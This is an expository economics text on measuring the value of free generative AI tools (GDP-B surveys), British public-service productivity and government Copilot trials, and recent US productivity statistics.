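National accounts value a company's output at the price customers pay. A free service from a commercial company therefore counts as zero, according to the United Nations' *Digitalisation*, a draft chapter of the international accounting rules. If a charity offered a chatbot for free, the accounts would instead value it at what it cost to produce.

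A free chatbot still adds to GDP when the company sells subscriptions or advertising. Suppose 100 people use one and five of them pay $20 a month. GDP includes the $100 they spend, which helps pay for everyone's computing. If the company also sells advertising, the advertisers recover the cost through the prices of their own products, which GDP also includes. GDP doesn't include the consumer surplus, which is the value all 100 users get beyond what they pay.

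Few people pay for AI tools. OpenAI has about 50 million subscribers, according to New England Public Media (2026), and Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, expects subscribers to always be a minority of its users. Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026), in *Competition in Generative AI*, studied card payments by 174 million consumers and found that about 2.9% of American consumers were paying for a major AI service in April 2026. Even so, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, report that AI model developers now account for a noticeable share of the software industry's output.

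A free product can reduce recorded spending. Suppose 100 people each pay $10 to have a letter proofread, and then a chatbot does it free for them and 50 others. Spending on proofreading falls by $1,000, although more people get the service. The original customers' saving is a transfer from the firms that used to charge them, but the 50 new users' gain is a new benefit. In the conference presentation *GDP-B*, Brynjolfsson (2025) gives the example of Wikipedia replacing printed encyclopaedias.

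### Adding free goods to GDP

GDP-B, in which the B stands for benefits, is an attempt to fill this gap. In its simplest version, set out by Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2019), in *GDP-B*, a country's total income is

T = GDP + w × z

where w is the yearly value of a free product to each user and z is the number of users. Nobody pays w, so economists have to estimate it. One way is a choice experiment, in which people choose between keeping a product and taking money to give it up. The smallest payment a person would take is their willingness to accept. Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Collis (2018), in *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being*, explored doing this with large online samples.

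Facebook was the first big test. The economists offered each of 2,885 American users a random sum, from $1 to $1,000, to leave Facebook for a month. They enforced the choice for one participant in 200 and checked for 30 days that those who took the money stayed off Facebook. The median user wanted $42.17 for the month, or $506 a year. For 202 million users, that comes to $102 billion a year. American GDP grew by 28.8% after inflation between 2003 and 2017. Including Facebook raises that to 29.5%, or about 0.05 percentage points more growth a year. A second version of GDP-B, which also estimates the price at which nobody would have wanted Facebook, adds 0.11 points a year.

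### One question and seven offers

In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) applied the method to chatbots. They surveyed 1,491 American users in July 2025 and another 2,000 in March 2026, of whom 1,908 remained after checks for careless answers. They screened out anyone who had never used generative AI, so the results describe only people who have used it.

Each person saw one offer, drawn at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500. The question was whether they would take that sum to give up tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot for a month, starting the next morning. One yes or no says little about one person's valuation. With hundreds of people at each price, though, the researchers could see how the share who accept rises with the offer. They fitted this curve:

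Pr(accept) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(α + β ln p)</sup>)

Here p is the offer, α sets how readily people accept in general, and β sets how strongly they respond to more money. Half of users accept when α + β ln p equals zero, so the median is e<sup>−α/β</sup>, which was $11.48 a month in March 2026.

The mean value is the area under a curve showing the share of users who would keep the tools at each price. A person who values them at $60 is included in that share at every price up to $60, so they count as $60 in the average. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured the area from $0 to $500 and got a mean of $124.50.

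The estimates use willingness to accept, the least someone would take to give up a tool, as the measure of consumer surplus, without subtracting the tool's price. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, which tracks the estimates, explains that the price is already accounted for. Someone who pays $20 a month for a tool worth $50 to them saves the $20 by giving it up, so they should accept $30.

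### Mean or median?

The researchers estimated the number of users by multiplying the population aged 18 to 64 by the share of adults who use generative AI, 56%. The national total is then

$124.50 × 115.33 million users × 12 months = $172.3 billion a year

The same calculation with the median gives $15.9 billion. An example with five imaginary users shows how the mean and median can give such different totals. If the users value the tools at $0, $2, $11, $110 and $500 a month, the mean is about $125 and the median is $11. Without the tools, the five would lose $623 a month in value, which is five times the mean, while multiplying the median by five gives only $55.

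The mean is therefore the right statistic for estimating a total, as long as the highest valuations are accurate. The median describes a typical user and isn't affected by a few extreme answers. If everyone valued the tools as the middle user does, the total would be $16 billion. This figure is still useful for comparison with Facebook's $102 billion, which also comes from a median. Comparing Facebook's figure with AI's $172 billion, which comes from a mean, would make chatbots look more valuable than Facebook was, even though their median-based total is much lower.

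| Survey | Mean per month | Median per month | Users | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 (Collis) | $98 | about $3 | 82.3 million | $97 billion |
| July 2025 | $98 | $3.39 or $2.27 | 98.8 million | $116 billion |
| March 2026 | $124.50 | $11.48 | 115.3 million | $172 billion |
| July 2026 | slightly below March | – | above March | $183 billion |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues give the median valuation for 2025 as $3.39 in their table of results but as $2.27 in parts of the text. The median therefore rose either more than threefold or fivefold by March. The total doesn't depend on the median. They also say that the number of users grew by 21%, but the numbers in the same table give 17%.

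The results of other surveys from the period vary more widely. In a December 2024 sample of 502 people, the median value placed on access to all chatbots was 52 cents. Brynjolfsson reported a preliminary median of $25 for ChatGPT alone, from surveys in December 2024 and March 2025. Access to every chatbot should be worth at least as much as access to one, so the wording and the sample must affect the results a good deal.

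### New users, slightly lower valuations

The rise from $116 billion to $172 billion came mostly from higher valuations. The increase from $98 to $124.50 per user would have added $31 billion if the number of users had stayed the same, and the growth in users would have added $19 billion at the old valuation. The remaining $5 billion comes from applying the increase in valuation to the additional users.

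That pattern reversed after March. By July 2026, the total had reached $183 billion, 58% more than a year earlier, but the average valuation had fallen slightly and all the growth since March came from new users. The number of users must have grown by at least 6%, to over 122 million. The average could fall even if nobody valued the tools less than before, because later users may have less use for them. In April, the pseudonymous blogger stevenc81 had suggested in *What AI is actually worth* (2026) that a flat or falling average would be a sign that novelty had inflated the earlier growth. A small fall over four months is consistent with either explanation.

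### What the $500 limit does

In March, 12% of the people offered $500 refused it. Nobody knows how much they would have accepted, so the researchers count no value above $500. They call this conservative, but it also makes the mean depend on the $500 cutoff.

The published mean and median imply a β of about 0.41. When β is below 1, the share of people who refuse falls so slowly as the offer rises that the area under the curve, and therefore the mean, would be infinite without a limit. The table shows results from the same curve with other limits.

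| Highest value counted | Mean per month | Total per year |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | about $65 | about $90 billion |
| $500 | $124.50 | $172 billion |
| $1,000 | about $200 | about $280 billion |

The curve also implies that about 18% of users would refuse $500, but only 12% did. It may therefore overstate the highest valuations, which matter most to the total. More offers above $200 would help settle this, since the survey has only one.

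The $172 billion estimate also depends on how a one-month value is converted to a yearly one. The researchers multiply by 12 and suggest that people might lose more from a full year without AI than from 12 separate months without it. In 2019, however, Brynjolfsson and colleagues noted that in hypothetical experiments, a year's access was worth about ten times a month's. At that ratio, the estimate would fall to about $144 billion.

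### Would people do what they say?

Nobody in the chatbot surveys would actually lose access or receive money. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that hypothetical answers may be biased, but argue that the bias probably stays much the same from one survey to the next, which makes the trend more reliable than the level. Collis adds that valuations of Facebook were 3.5 times as high when the stakes were real. If the same is true of chatbots, the estimate is too low. Facebook may be a poor guide, though, because leaving it cuts people off from their friends.

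A real test would be harder to run for chatbots. Researchers could check remotely whether someone had logged in to Facebook, but a person who has promised to give up AI can open any of a dozen free tools. Testing what people will pay is easier. In *PRISM-X* (2026), participants bid for a week's subscription to an AI assistant. Anyone who bid at least the researchers' cost of providing it could buy it at that cost, so nobody gained by bidding more or less than they thought it was worth.

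People usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. stevenc81 cites a review of earlier experiments in which the ratio averaged about seven to one. Dividing $124.50 by seven gives about $18 a month and a national total of about $25 billion. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had already argued that willingness to accept is the proper measure for something people already have. That is fair if the question is how much compensation users would need for losing AI. What they could be charged depends on their willingness to pay, and an average ratio from many unrelated goods gives only a rough estimate of that.

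People give much lower figures when surveys ask what they would pay. Recon Analytics (2026) asked nearly 25,000 Americans who use the free version of ChatGPT what they would pay for it. Those who use it several times a day said $11.80 a month on average, and those who use it a few times a month said $4.92. But the people who value ChatGPT most may already subscribe, which would exclude them from the sample.

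stevenc81 also points out that about 94% of ChatGPT's weekly users don't subscribe, although the cheapest plan he considers costs $20, and concludes that the $124.50 can't be right. Turning down a subscription shows only that the paid version isn't worth $20 more than the free one. It doesn't show what the free one is worth. Even without a free version, the survey's own curve implies that 56% of users would rather have $20 than a month of AI, so a mean of $124.50 is compatible with most people refusing to pay.

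### Who answered the survey?

The respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The researchers matched them to the American population by age, gender and ethnicity, but people who take online surveys may still be unusually keen on technology. The researchers reply that they study only AI users and take the number of users from another source.

This adjustment corrects the number of users, but not for the possibility that the surveyed users like AI more than typical users do. A quarter of the respondents had a paid subscription. If 2.9% of consumers pay, as Egan and colleagues found, and 56% use AI, only about 5% of users pay. Part of the gap exists because the survey also counts subscriptions that employers pay for, but that probably doesn't explain all of it.

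The total could also be too low. It leaves out users aged 65 or over, and the researchers note that people may forget about the AI built into search engines and other products when they name their price.

### Work, substitutes and harm

Nearly half of the respondents used AI for work, and some of the benefit of that use is already in GDP. Suppose AI lets a freelance translator earn an extra $300 a month. She would want at least $300 a month to give it up, but her earnings are part of GDP, so adding the $300 again in GDP-B would count it twice. An employee whose pay wouldn't change has no reason to include the employer's gain in their answer, and may count only the trouble AI saves them. stevenc81 would exclude all work use, which would also discard the value of that saved trouble.

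He would reduce the estimate again because people could turn to search engines, Wikipedia or colleagues, but these would still be available during the month without AI, and respondents could take them into account when they answered. People use 2.6 AI products on average, but this doesn't lower the figure either, because the offer was for giving up all of them. However, the paper describes the question as covering "all AI tools", while the wording in its printed questionnaire is "any AI tool". Someone who thought they had to give up only one might ask for very little.

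The sum users demand to give up a chatbot can rise over time even if the chatbot does not improve, because the substitutes for it can get worse. If people stop contributing to websites that used to answer their questions, living without a chatbot becomes harder. Activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers help one another, has fallen since ChatGPT appeared. Users surveyed today compare AI with the alternatives that remain, not with those they had in 2022.

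Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their account of welfare is incomplete. It leaves out the companies' profits, effects on other people, compulsive use, changes in users' skills and faster scientific discovery. Brynjolfsson cites a study that attributed 31% of social media use to a lack of self-control. If some chatbot use is similar, people may demand a high price to give up a habit they would be better off without. They may also value bad advice because they can't tell that it is bad. The health workers in Kano liked the AI's suggestions even though the suggestions barely improved their decisions.

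stevenc81's corrected estimate is about $25 billion a year, with a range of $5 billion to $60 billion. Some of his objections justify a lower estimate, particularly the one about work, but his discount for substitutes is hard to defend. The upper limit and the makeup of the sample could change the total by more than most of the faults he lists.

### How much do the companies keep?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the $172 billion with the about $14.2 billion that consumers worldwide spent on such tools in 2025. They conclude that users get most of the benefit, as Nordhaus found for earlier technologies. stevenc81 objects that American spending on AI was about $49 billion in 2025, but $37 billion of that was spending by businesses, whose benefits the survey doesn't cover. Revenue also overstates what AI companies gain, because they pay for computing and staff out of it.

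Evidence from actual purchases is consistent with the survey. Egan and colleagues found that the major AI companies keep only 20% to 45% of their paying customers for a year, and that customers are more likely to switch when a new model comes out. They estimate that consumers are very sensitive to price and increasingly see the services as interchangeable. Unless one company's models become much better than the rest, competition should hold prices down and leave users with a large share of the benefit.

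### Who gains most?

How often people use AI is the best predictor of how much they value it. With other characteristics held constant, the median valuation was $36.90 a month higher among regular users than among infrequent ones. It was $19.40 higher for Asian than for white respondents, $9.40 higher for men than for women, and $9.10 higher for people who used AI at work. Older users valued it somewhat more than younger ones, as did people who used it for technical help or to find information compared with those who didn't. Using it for writing or having a college degree made no clear difference, and income was only weakly linked to valuation.

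*The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) examines who starts using AI, based on web browsing records from the home computers of over 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024. Younger and richer households took up ChatGPT faster, and the gap widened over time. Poorer households may gain as much as richer ones when they use a free chatbot, but they are less likely to use it.

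The browsing records also give a measure of the benefit that doesn't rely on what people say. Households that adopted ChatGPT spent more time on leisure sites and about the same amount of time on tasks such as studying and looking for jobs. Blank and colleagues infer that ChatGPT made those tasks 76% to 176% more efficient and that people spent the time they saved on leisure. GDP doesn't count unpaid work at home, so it would miss this gain even if people had to pay for ChatGPT.

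The size of that effect is doubtful. The estimate comes from instrumental variables, the method behind the largest loss estimated for American factories, and has the same weakness. The researchers used households' browsing in 2021 to predict how useful a chatbot would be to them. A one-standard-deviation increase in predicted usefulness raised the share of households that had tried ChatGPT by only 2.5 percentage points, so the method multiplies any difference between households by 40. The estimate that adopters' leisure browsing rose about 4.5-fold therefore comes from a difference of roughly 4% between households with higher and lower predicted usefulness. The records also omit phones, so some of the change could be people moving between devices. They show how long people spent on a task but not how well they did it, so the researchers used a model to convert browsing times into efficiency.

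## How is a gain counted when a public service has no price?

Like free chatbots, most public services have no price. National accounts usually value them at what they cost to produce, so an office that does the same work with fewer staff can appear to produce less. For many services, British statisticians now count the work done instead. But the British government's test of an AI assistant with 20,000 staff mainly measured how much time they thought they had saved.

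### Output measured by its cost

In a competitive market, a price reflects both what a product costs to make and what buyers expect to gain from it. The UK Statistics Authority's *National Statistician’s Independent Review of the Measurement of Public Services Productivity* (2025) explains that where there is no price, cost can stand in for value. Statisticians add up the costs of staff, purchases and wear on equipment, remove the effect of price rises, and assume that output grew as fast as these inputs, so measured productivity cannot change.

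Suppose a benefits office decides 10,000 cases a year in 20,000 staff hours. With AI, it decides the same number in 18,000 hours. For simplicity, staff time is its only input.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff hours | 20,000 | 18,000 | −10% |
| Output, measured by inputs | 100 | 90 | −10% |
| Productivity, measured by inputs | 100 | 100 | none |
| Output, measured by cases | 100 | 100 | none |
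| Productivity, measured by cases | 100 | 111 | +11% |

Real offices also pay for buildings, computers and outside services. In Britain's benefits administration, staff make up about 48% of inputs. A 10% cut in hours would therefore reduce total inputs by 4.8% and raise productivity by about 5%.

The convention can also overstate output. If the office bought an AI system that nobody used, its inputs and measured output would both rise. The Office for National Statistics reports that inputs to immigration and citizenship services grew by 20.6% in 2023, mainly because of demand for asylum services, including expensive extra accommodation. Measured output grew by the same amount, whether or not anyone got a decision sooner.

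### Counting cases, pupils and treatments

In 2003, Britain's national statistician asked the economist Tony Atkinson to find a better method of measuring what public services produce. Since the Atkinson Review appeared in 2005, statisticians have counted the activities of the largest services, such as hospital treatments and pupils taught, and adjusted the count for quality.

Some activities take far more work than others, so the Office for National Statistics weights each one by its cost:

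output this year / output last year = Σ wR

Here w is an activity's share of last year's costs, and R is this year's quantity divided by last year's. Suppose an office decided 5,000 simple cases at £20 each and 1,000 complex ones at £300 each last year, so complex cases made up 75% of its costs. This year, with AI, it decides 20% more simple cases but 4% fewer complex ones. The number of decisions rises by 16%, but output rises by only 2% (0.25 × 1.20 + 0.75 × 0.96 = 1.02).

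Weighting each service by its cost can hide a saving when a cheaper version replaces an expensive one. Suppose a clinic replaces half of its 1,000 consultations, which cost £40 each, with online ones that cost £10 and are just as good. Its costs fall from £40,000 to £25,000. Weighted by cost, an online consultation counts for a quarter as much as an ordinary one, so output falls by 37.5%, the same as inputs, and measured productivity doesn't change. If the two count equally, measured productivity rises by 60%.

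The UK Statistics Authority recommends considering equal weights for services that have the same value but different costs. Statisticians already do something similar for Universal Credit, which replaced several older benefits. They weight it and the older benefits by the money claimants receive, so that cheaper administration can be counted as higher productivity.

### Adjusting for mistakes

Simply counting decisions gives a wrong decision the same weight as a right one. For benefits, the Office for National Statistics corrects this with official estimates of fraud and error. If the government overpays by 2% of benefit spending and underpays by another 2%, the total error rate is 4% and the correctness rate is 96%. Subtracting one from the other would wrongly give an error rate of zero.

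Output then rises or falls in proportion to correctness. If errors drop from 4% to 3%, correctness rises from 96% to 97%, which adds about 1% to output. If the error rate were used instead, the same change would count as a 25% improvement.

If AI lets the benefits office work faster but reduces its accuracy from 96% to 92%, its quality-adjusted output falls by 4.2%, and its productivity rises by 6.5% instead of 11%.

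This adjustment is only a rough guide to how well the office serves claimants. It treats a pound overpaid and a pound underpaid as equally bad, although the underpayment may leave someone unable to pay the rent. It also includes fraud by claimants, which the office can only partly control, and leaves out how long people wait.

Adjusting for quality can turn a measured rise in output into a fall. In 2023, the output of courts, prisons, probation and fire services grew by 2.9% before quality adjustment. But court delays, reoffending and prison safety got worse, and after adjustment output fell by 4.7%.

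### Services that still lack a proper measure

The table shows how the Office for National Statistics measured the main services in its annual figures for 2023. It leaves out social care, where the methods vary between parts of the UK.

| Service | Share of spending | What counts as output | Quality adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 38.6% | Mostly treatments, tests and consultations | Survival, health gains, waiting times, patients' experience |
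| Education | 16.3% | Pupils, adjusted for attendance | Attainment, well-being, gap for disadvantaged pupils |
| Courts, prisons, probation and fire | 3.1% | Cases, prisoners, people supervised, incidents | Court delays, reoffending, prison safety |
| Benefits administration | 1.5% | Claims | Fraud and error |
| Tax administration | 0.7% | Mostly taxpayers | Gap between tax due and tax paid |
| Police | 3.8% | Closed investigations and some incidents; inputs for the rest | None |
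| Defence | 9.1% | Inputs | None |
| Immigration and citizenship | 1.5% | Inputs | None |
| Other services | 16.1% | Inputs | None |

Services measured entirely by inputs account for more than a quarter of spending. Quality adjustments, where they exist, arrive late. The quarterly estimates that the Office for National Statistics published in November 2026 don't include changes in quality after 2023, so they don't show whether AI has made public services more or less accurate since then.

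In its review, the UK Statistics Authority recommended keeping Atkinson's principles and extending them to more services. It asked statisticians to develop direct measures for defence and immigration and a quality adjustment for the police. It also made uncollected tax the priority for measuring the quality of tax administration. Statisticians have since introduced that adjustment and begun to count some police work.

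The review also recommends valuing services that prevent later problems by the spending they are likely to avoid, because their low cost can understate their value. A £100 stop-smoking course that reduced the chance of a £20,000 operation by two percentage points would count as £400. Britain plans to include quality adjustments in GDP under new international accounting rules.

### Twenty-six minutes a day

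Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. Twelve British public bodies tried it from the end of September to the end of December 2024. According to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, equivalent to 13 working days a year.

The figure comes from a survey in which staff chose a range for their average daily saving, from less than five minutes to more than an hour. The researchers used the midpoint of each range and counted the highest range as 60 minutes. About 36% of the people with licences replied. If none of the others saved any time, the average across all licence holders would be about nine minutes a day.

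The Department for Business and Trade took part in this trial with 1,000 licences (Thomas and Woolgar, 2025, *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report*). It also ran its own evaluation, so the two studies cover some of the same people. The department's report, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), looked more closely at individual tasks.

| | Cross-government trial | Department for Business and Trade |
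|---|---|---|
| Licences | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| Main evidence | Survey with 7,115 replies | One-week diaries from 300 people |
| Time saved | Staff estimate per day | Staff estimate per task |
| Correction for unused results and extra tasks | No | Yes |
| Staff without Copilot | None | Six interviewed, five given test tasks |
| Output of the service | Not measured | Not measured |

In the diaries, staff recorded how long each task took with Copilot and estimated how long it would have taken without it. The department counted the time spent as a loss if staff didn't use the result or did the task only because they had Copilot. For example, half an hour spent making a picture that someone would not otherwise have made counted as half an hour lost. This rule may be too strict, since some of the extra work could have been useful.

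Multiplying the average saving for each type of task by the number of tasks gives a total of about 610 hours for the week. Staff therefore thought they had saved an average of roughly 25 minutes each per working day, almost the same as in the larger trial. Without the corrections, the average would have been about 55 minutes.

The department also timed a few people on set tasks, and a marker who did not know which of them had used Copilot assessed the results. Accuracy scores are out of 5.

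| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Making slides | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Copilot users were slower and less accurate at data analysis, although the average saving recorded in the diaries for such tasks was 36 minutes. With only six people using Copilot and five working without it, differences in skill could explain these results. But they show why evaluators need to check the work as well as ask people how much time they saved.

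### Why time savings may not raise productivity

The department found no robust evidence that the time saved had led to higher productivity, but it says this was not a key aim of the evaluation and that it collected little data on the question. The finding therefore does not show that Copilot failed to raise productivity.

Staff can save time without producing more. Saving 26 minutes frees about 6% of a 7.4-hour working day. A caseworker could use that time to decide about 6% more cases, or to check decisions, which would leave the number of cases the same but perhaps reduce mistakes. Some staff in the department said they used the time for more strategic work, while others attended training or took a lunchtime walk. Like the Danish chatbot users, they often used the time for something else, which makes the gain hard to trace.

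The government pays for the same hours as before, plus the software. Unless output or quality improves, productivity falls slightly. Official statistics are unlikely to show a fall or a gain for a business department, because economic affairs is classed among the "other" services, where measured productivity can't change.

The department could have learned more from its trial. It gave about 70% of the licences to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff, whose work it could have compared with that of similar staff who were not chosen. This would have required measuring both groups' output, such as letters answered or applications processed, and checking its quality.

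### What a convincing evaluation would record

An evaluation should follow the service from before it adopts the tool until staff are used to it, and compare the results with those of similar offices that don't yet have the tool. Introducing the tool one office at a time, in random order, would make the comparison fair. The table gives hypothetical results for a benefits service.

| | AI offices before | AI offices after | Other offices before | Other offices after |
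|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases decided | 10,000 | 11,000 | 10,000 | 10,400 |
| Staff hours | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Correctness | 96% | 94% | 96% | 96% |
| Median wait | 60 days | 50 days | 60 days | 57 days |

The AI offices decide 10% more cases, but the other offices also decide 4% more, so AI accounts for a gain of about 5.8%. Allowing for the fall in correctness reduces this to 3.6%. If licences, training and support add 1% to total inputs, productivity rises by 2.5%. Claimants also wait seven days less than they would without AI, but the productivity figure doesn't include this.

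Reviewers could measure errors by deciding a random sample of cases again without knowing which offices used AI. The evaluation should count simple and complex cases separately, because an office can speed up by leaving the hard ones until later. It should also record overtime, appeals and the longest waits, because people with difficult cases may wait longer even when the median wait falls.

Many departments may lack the figures for the "before" columns. The National Audit Office's *Government urged to improve cost data to help boost public service productivity* found that departments know what their services cost in total but often don't know what causes those costs. In his 2026 address, the head of the audit office, Gareth Davies, called for better cost information alongside AI. Government Transformation's *NAO chief urges Whitehall to pair AI with cost transparency* reports his warning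 that public services will struggle to win confidence unless they can show that technology improves results for citizens.

Departments also have to decide how to use the time saved. If 20,000 staff each save 26 minutes a day, that adds up to the working time of about 1,170 full-time employees. But the time is spread in small pieces across 12 organisations, so nobody can simply move it to a service with a long queue. The National Audit Office's *Effective government workforce planning is key* urges departments to plan now for how AI will change staffing levels, roles and skills, so they can achieve the savings they expect.

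## Do the gains appear in national productivity figures?

American productivity has grown faster since 2019 than in the decade before. Economists disagree about how much AI has contributed, because the faster growth began before ChatGPT existed and the national figures are too noisy to show a small effect.

### The American record

In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour in American business outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6%, according to preliminary official figures in Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Output grew at a 3.7% rate and hours worked at 0.1%. An annual rate is how much productivity would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a year, so the rise over the three months was about 0.9%. Productivity was 2.1% higher than a year earlier.

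Manufacturing productivity grew much more slowly, at an annual rate of 0.3%. It rose by 2.2% in durable goods, such as cars and machinery, and fell by 1.7% in other goods.

The table gives average annual growth over longer periods, mostly from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' September release, *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

| | Business outside farming | Manufacturing |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average | 2.1% (since 1947) | 2.1% (since 1987) |
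| 2007 to 2019 | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| Since the end of 2019 | 2.2% (to third quarter of 2026) | 0.5% (to second quarter of 2026) |

If productivity had kept growing at 1.5% a year after 2019, Americans would now produce almost 5% less per hour than they do. But this faster growth only matches the post-war average, and manufacturing productivity is still growing far more slowly than its own post-war average. AI adoption reduced productivity at some factories, but manufacturing's weak growth began in 2007, long before many of them used AI.

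The timing also makes it unlikely that AI caused the whole improvement. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, says the gains so far predate AI (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*). Productivity growth also slowed from 3.0% in 2024 to 2.1% in 2025, even as AI use spread.

### The case for a take-off

In February 2026, Erik Brynjolfsson argued in the Financial Times that AI's effect on productivity had become visible. Ma (2026) summarises his reasoning in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*. A revision had lowered the estimate of jobs America added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while GDP appeared to have grown at an annual rate of 3.7% in the fourth quarter. If output grew that much with hardly any more workers, each worker must have produced more. He estimated that productivity grew by 2.7%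 in 2025, nearly twice the 1.4% average of the previous decade.

Later figures weaken this case. BLS estimates that productivity grew 2.1% in 2025, or 2.5% from the fourth quarter of 2024 to the fourth quarter of 2025. It also estimates that business output grew at a rate of only 1.3% in the fourth quarter of 2025.

Brynjolfsson himself said that confirming a trend would require several more periods of sustained growth. Since then, productivity has grown at annual rates of 0.8%, 2.1% and 3.6% in successive quarters. But year-over-year growth slowed from 2.9% in the first quarter to 2.1% in the third, so there is still no clear acceleration.

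Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, a research firm, found support for Brynjolfsson's view in the information and communication technology industries. Their output rose in the third quarter of 2025 while their employment fell, which Brown took to mean that AI was contributing a lot to productivity. These industries employ many programmers, and experiments have found large gains for programmers. But they also sell the equipment and services that other companies need for AI, so the investment boom could have raised their output.

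Torsten Slok of Apollo wrote that "AI is everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data". He saw no sign of it in employment, productivity or inflation, or in the profit margins of large companies outside the seven technology giants. Margins are a poor test, though, because competition could force firms to pass their savings on to customers.

### Investment, hiring and revisions

AI can raise national productivity before anyone uses it well, because building data centres counts as output. PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* cites a Wall Street Journal report from August 2026 that AI-related developments could account for about a third of American growth. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* suggests that the growth Brynjolfsson cited may come more from this spending than from the use of AI. It also notes that he co-founded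 a company that helps businesses adopt AI.

Suppose an economy produces $100,000 of output in 1,000 hours, or $100 an hour. Data-centre construction then adds $2,000 of output and 10 hours of work. Output per hour rises to $100.99, although the original businesses are no more efficient. Imported chips don't have this effect, because GDP includes only what the country produces.

Once the equipment is in use, it can raise labour productivity by giving each worker more capital:

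growth in output per hour = capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour + effect of workers' skills + growth in total factor productivity

If capital receives 40% of income, a 3% rise in capital per hour raises output per hour by 1.2%, even if total factor productivity does not change. Serdar Ozkan, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, says the data show no meaningful rise in productivity after allowing for investment (Lichtenberg 2026, *Fed study*).

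Weak hiring is another possible explanation. Matthew Martin of Oxford Economics told Marketplace's *Labor productivity should show growth this week* (2026) that slow growth in the labour force was holding down hours worked while output remained strong. A smaller workforce would normally produce less, but productivity can still rise if firms ask more of their existing staff, or if most of the people they don't hire would have been beginners.

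AI may allow some firms to manage without new staff, but technology companies also hired too many people during the pandemic and would have cut back anyway. Nicole Cervi of Wells Fargo says productivity may be held back when few people change jobs, because fewer find work that suits their skills.

Productivity data are unreliable over short periods. In 2025, quarterly growth rates were −0.9%, 4.2%, 5.2% and 1.6%. In November 2026, statisticians raised their estimate for the second quarter from 1.4% to 2.1%.

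Earlier in the year, BLS had reduced its estimates of hours worked in six quarters of 2024 and 2025 without changing its estimates of output. That raised estimated average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% a year. The 0.2-point revision is larger than many plausible estimates of AI's yearly effect on productivity growth.

### Bottlenecks and cheaper output

Ozkan and two colleagues at the St. Louis Fed used an AI model to search about 490,000 transcripts of calls that executives at 5,198 American companies held with investors between 2000 and 2025. By 2025, executives mentioned AI in about 15% of their remarks on productivity, but roughly 95% of those mentions concerned future gains, so less than 1% of all remarks on productivity described a gain that AI had already produced.

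Executives have reason to sound optimistic to investors, but companies that spoke positively about AI also increased their investment and research spending.

Other research from the same bank estimated that generative AI had raised productivity by 1.1% between 2022 and late 2024. Lichtenberg calls this modest compared with total productivity growth of 1.6% in 2023 and 2.3% in 2024, but the estimated gain would be more than a quarter of the growth over those two years. An effect of that size could matter a lot and still be hard to identify in national data.

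Bottlenecks may explain why large gains on single tasks raise overall productivity so little. Suppose a report takes ten hours of staff time, four for drafting and six for meetings and checks. If AI halves the drafting time, the report takes eight hours and output per hour rises by 25%. Even if drafting took no time, the report would still take six hours, which limits the rise to 67%. For a larger rise, the office would have to hold fewer meetings or speed up its checks.

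Gains can also be concentrated in a few industries. The Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City found that a small group of industries accounted for most of the recent improvement in productivity.

Ozkan suggests that AI's gains may also go unmeasured because AI makes its products so abundant that they lose value. Suppose a designer used to sell 10 illustrations at $100 each and now, with AI, sells 100 at $10. Revenue is still $1,000. As with the translation office's price cut, the gain disappears from national statistics only if the price index doesn't capture the fall in price. That could happen if statisticians treat an AI-generated illustration as a different product.

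If customers wanted only 20 illustrations at the new price, they would spend $200. Illustration would then make up a smaller part of the economy, and further improvements in it would add less to national growth. The customers would still benefit from the lower price.

### Growth from more work

The American growth accounts separate total factor productivity from increases in labour and capital. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA, 2026) published figures up to 2024 that cover the whole economy, including government. The table shows average annual growth and how many percentage points each source contributed.

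| | 1997–2021 | 2021–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in output | 2.28 | 2.68 |
| From capital | 1.12 | 0.95 |
| From labour | 0.51 | 1.13 |
| From total factor productivity | 0.66 | 0.60 |

The faster growth after 2021 came from more labour, while total factor productivity grew slightly more slowly than before. The accounts show little sign of the data-centre boom by 2024. Computer hardware's contribution to growth fell from 0.13 to 0.04 points, although software's rose from 0.19 to 0.29.

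Sectors differed widely within the total. Manufacturing's contribution to total factor productivity growth fell from 0.25 points to −0.05. The contribution from a broad group of services, including professional work, health care and restaurants, rose from 0.10 to 0.28.

Nine of the 11 industries that used AI most had faster total factor productivity growth than the economy as a whole between 2021 and 2024. The bureau doesn't claim that AI was the cause. An industry's productivity growth can also be above average without having increased, so this comparison is weaker than one that accounts for earlier growth.

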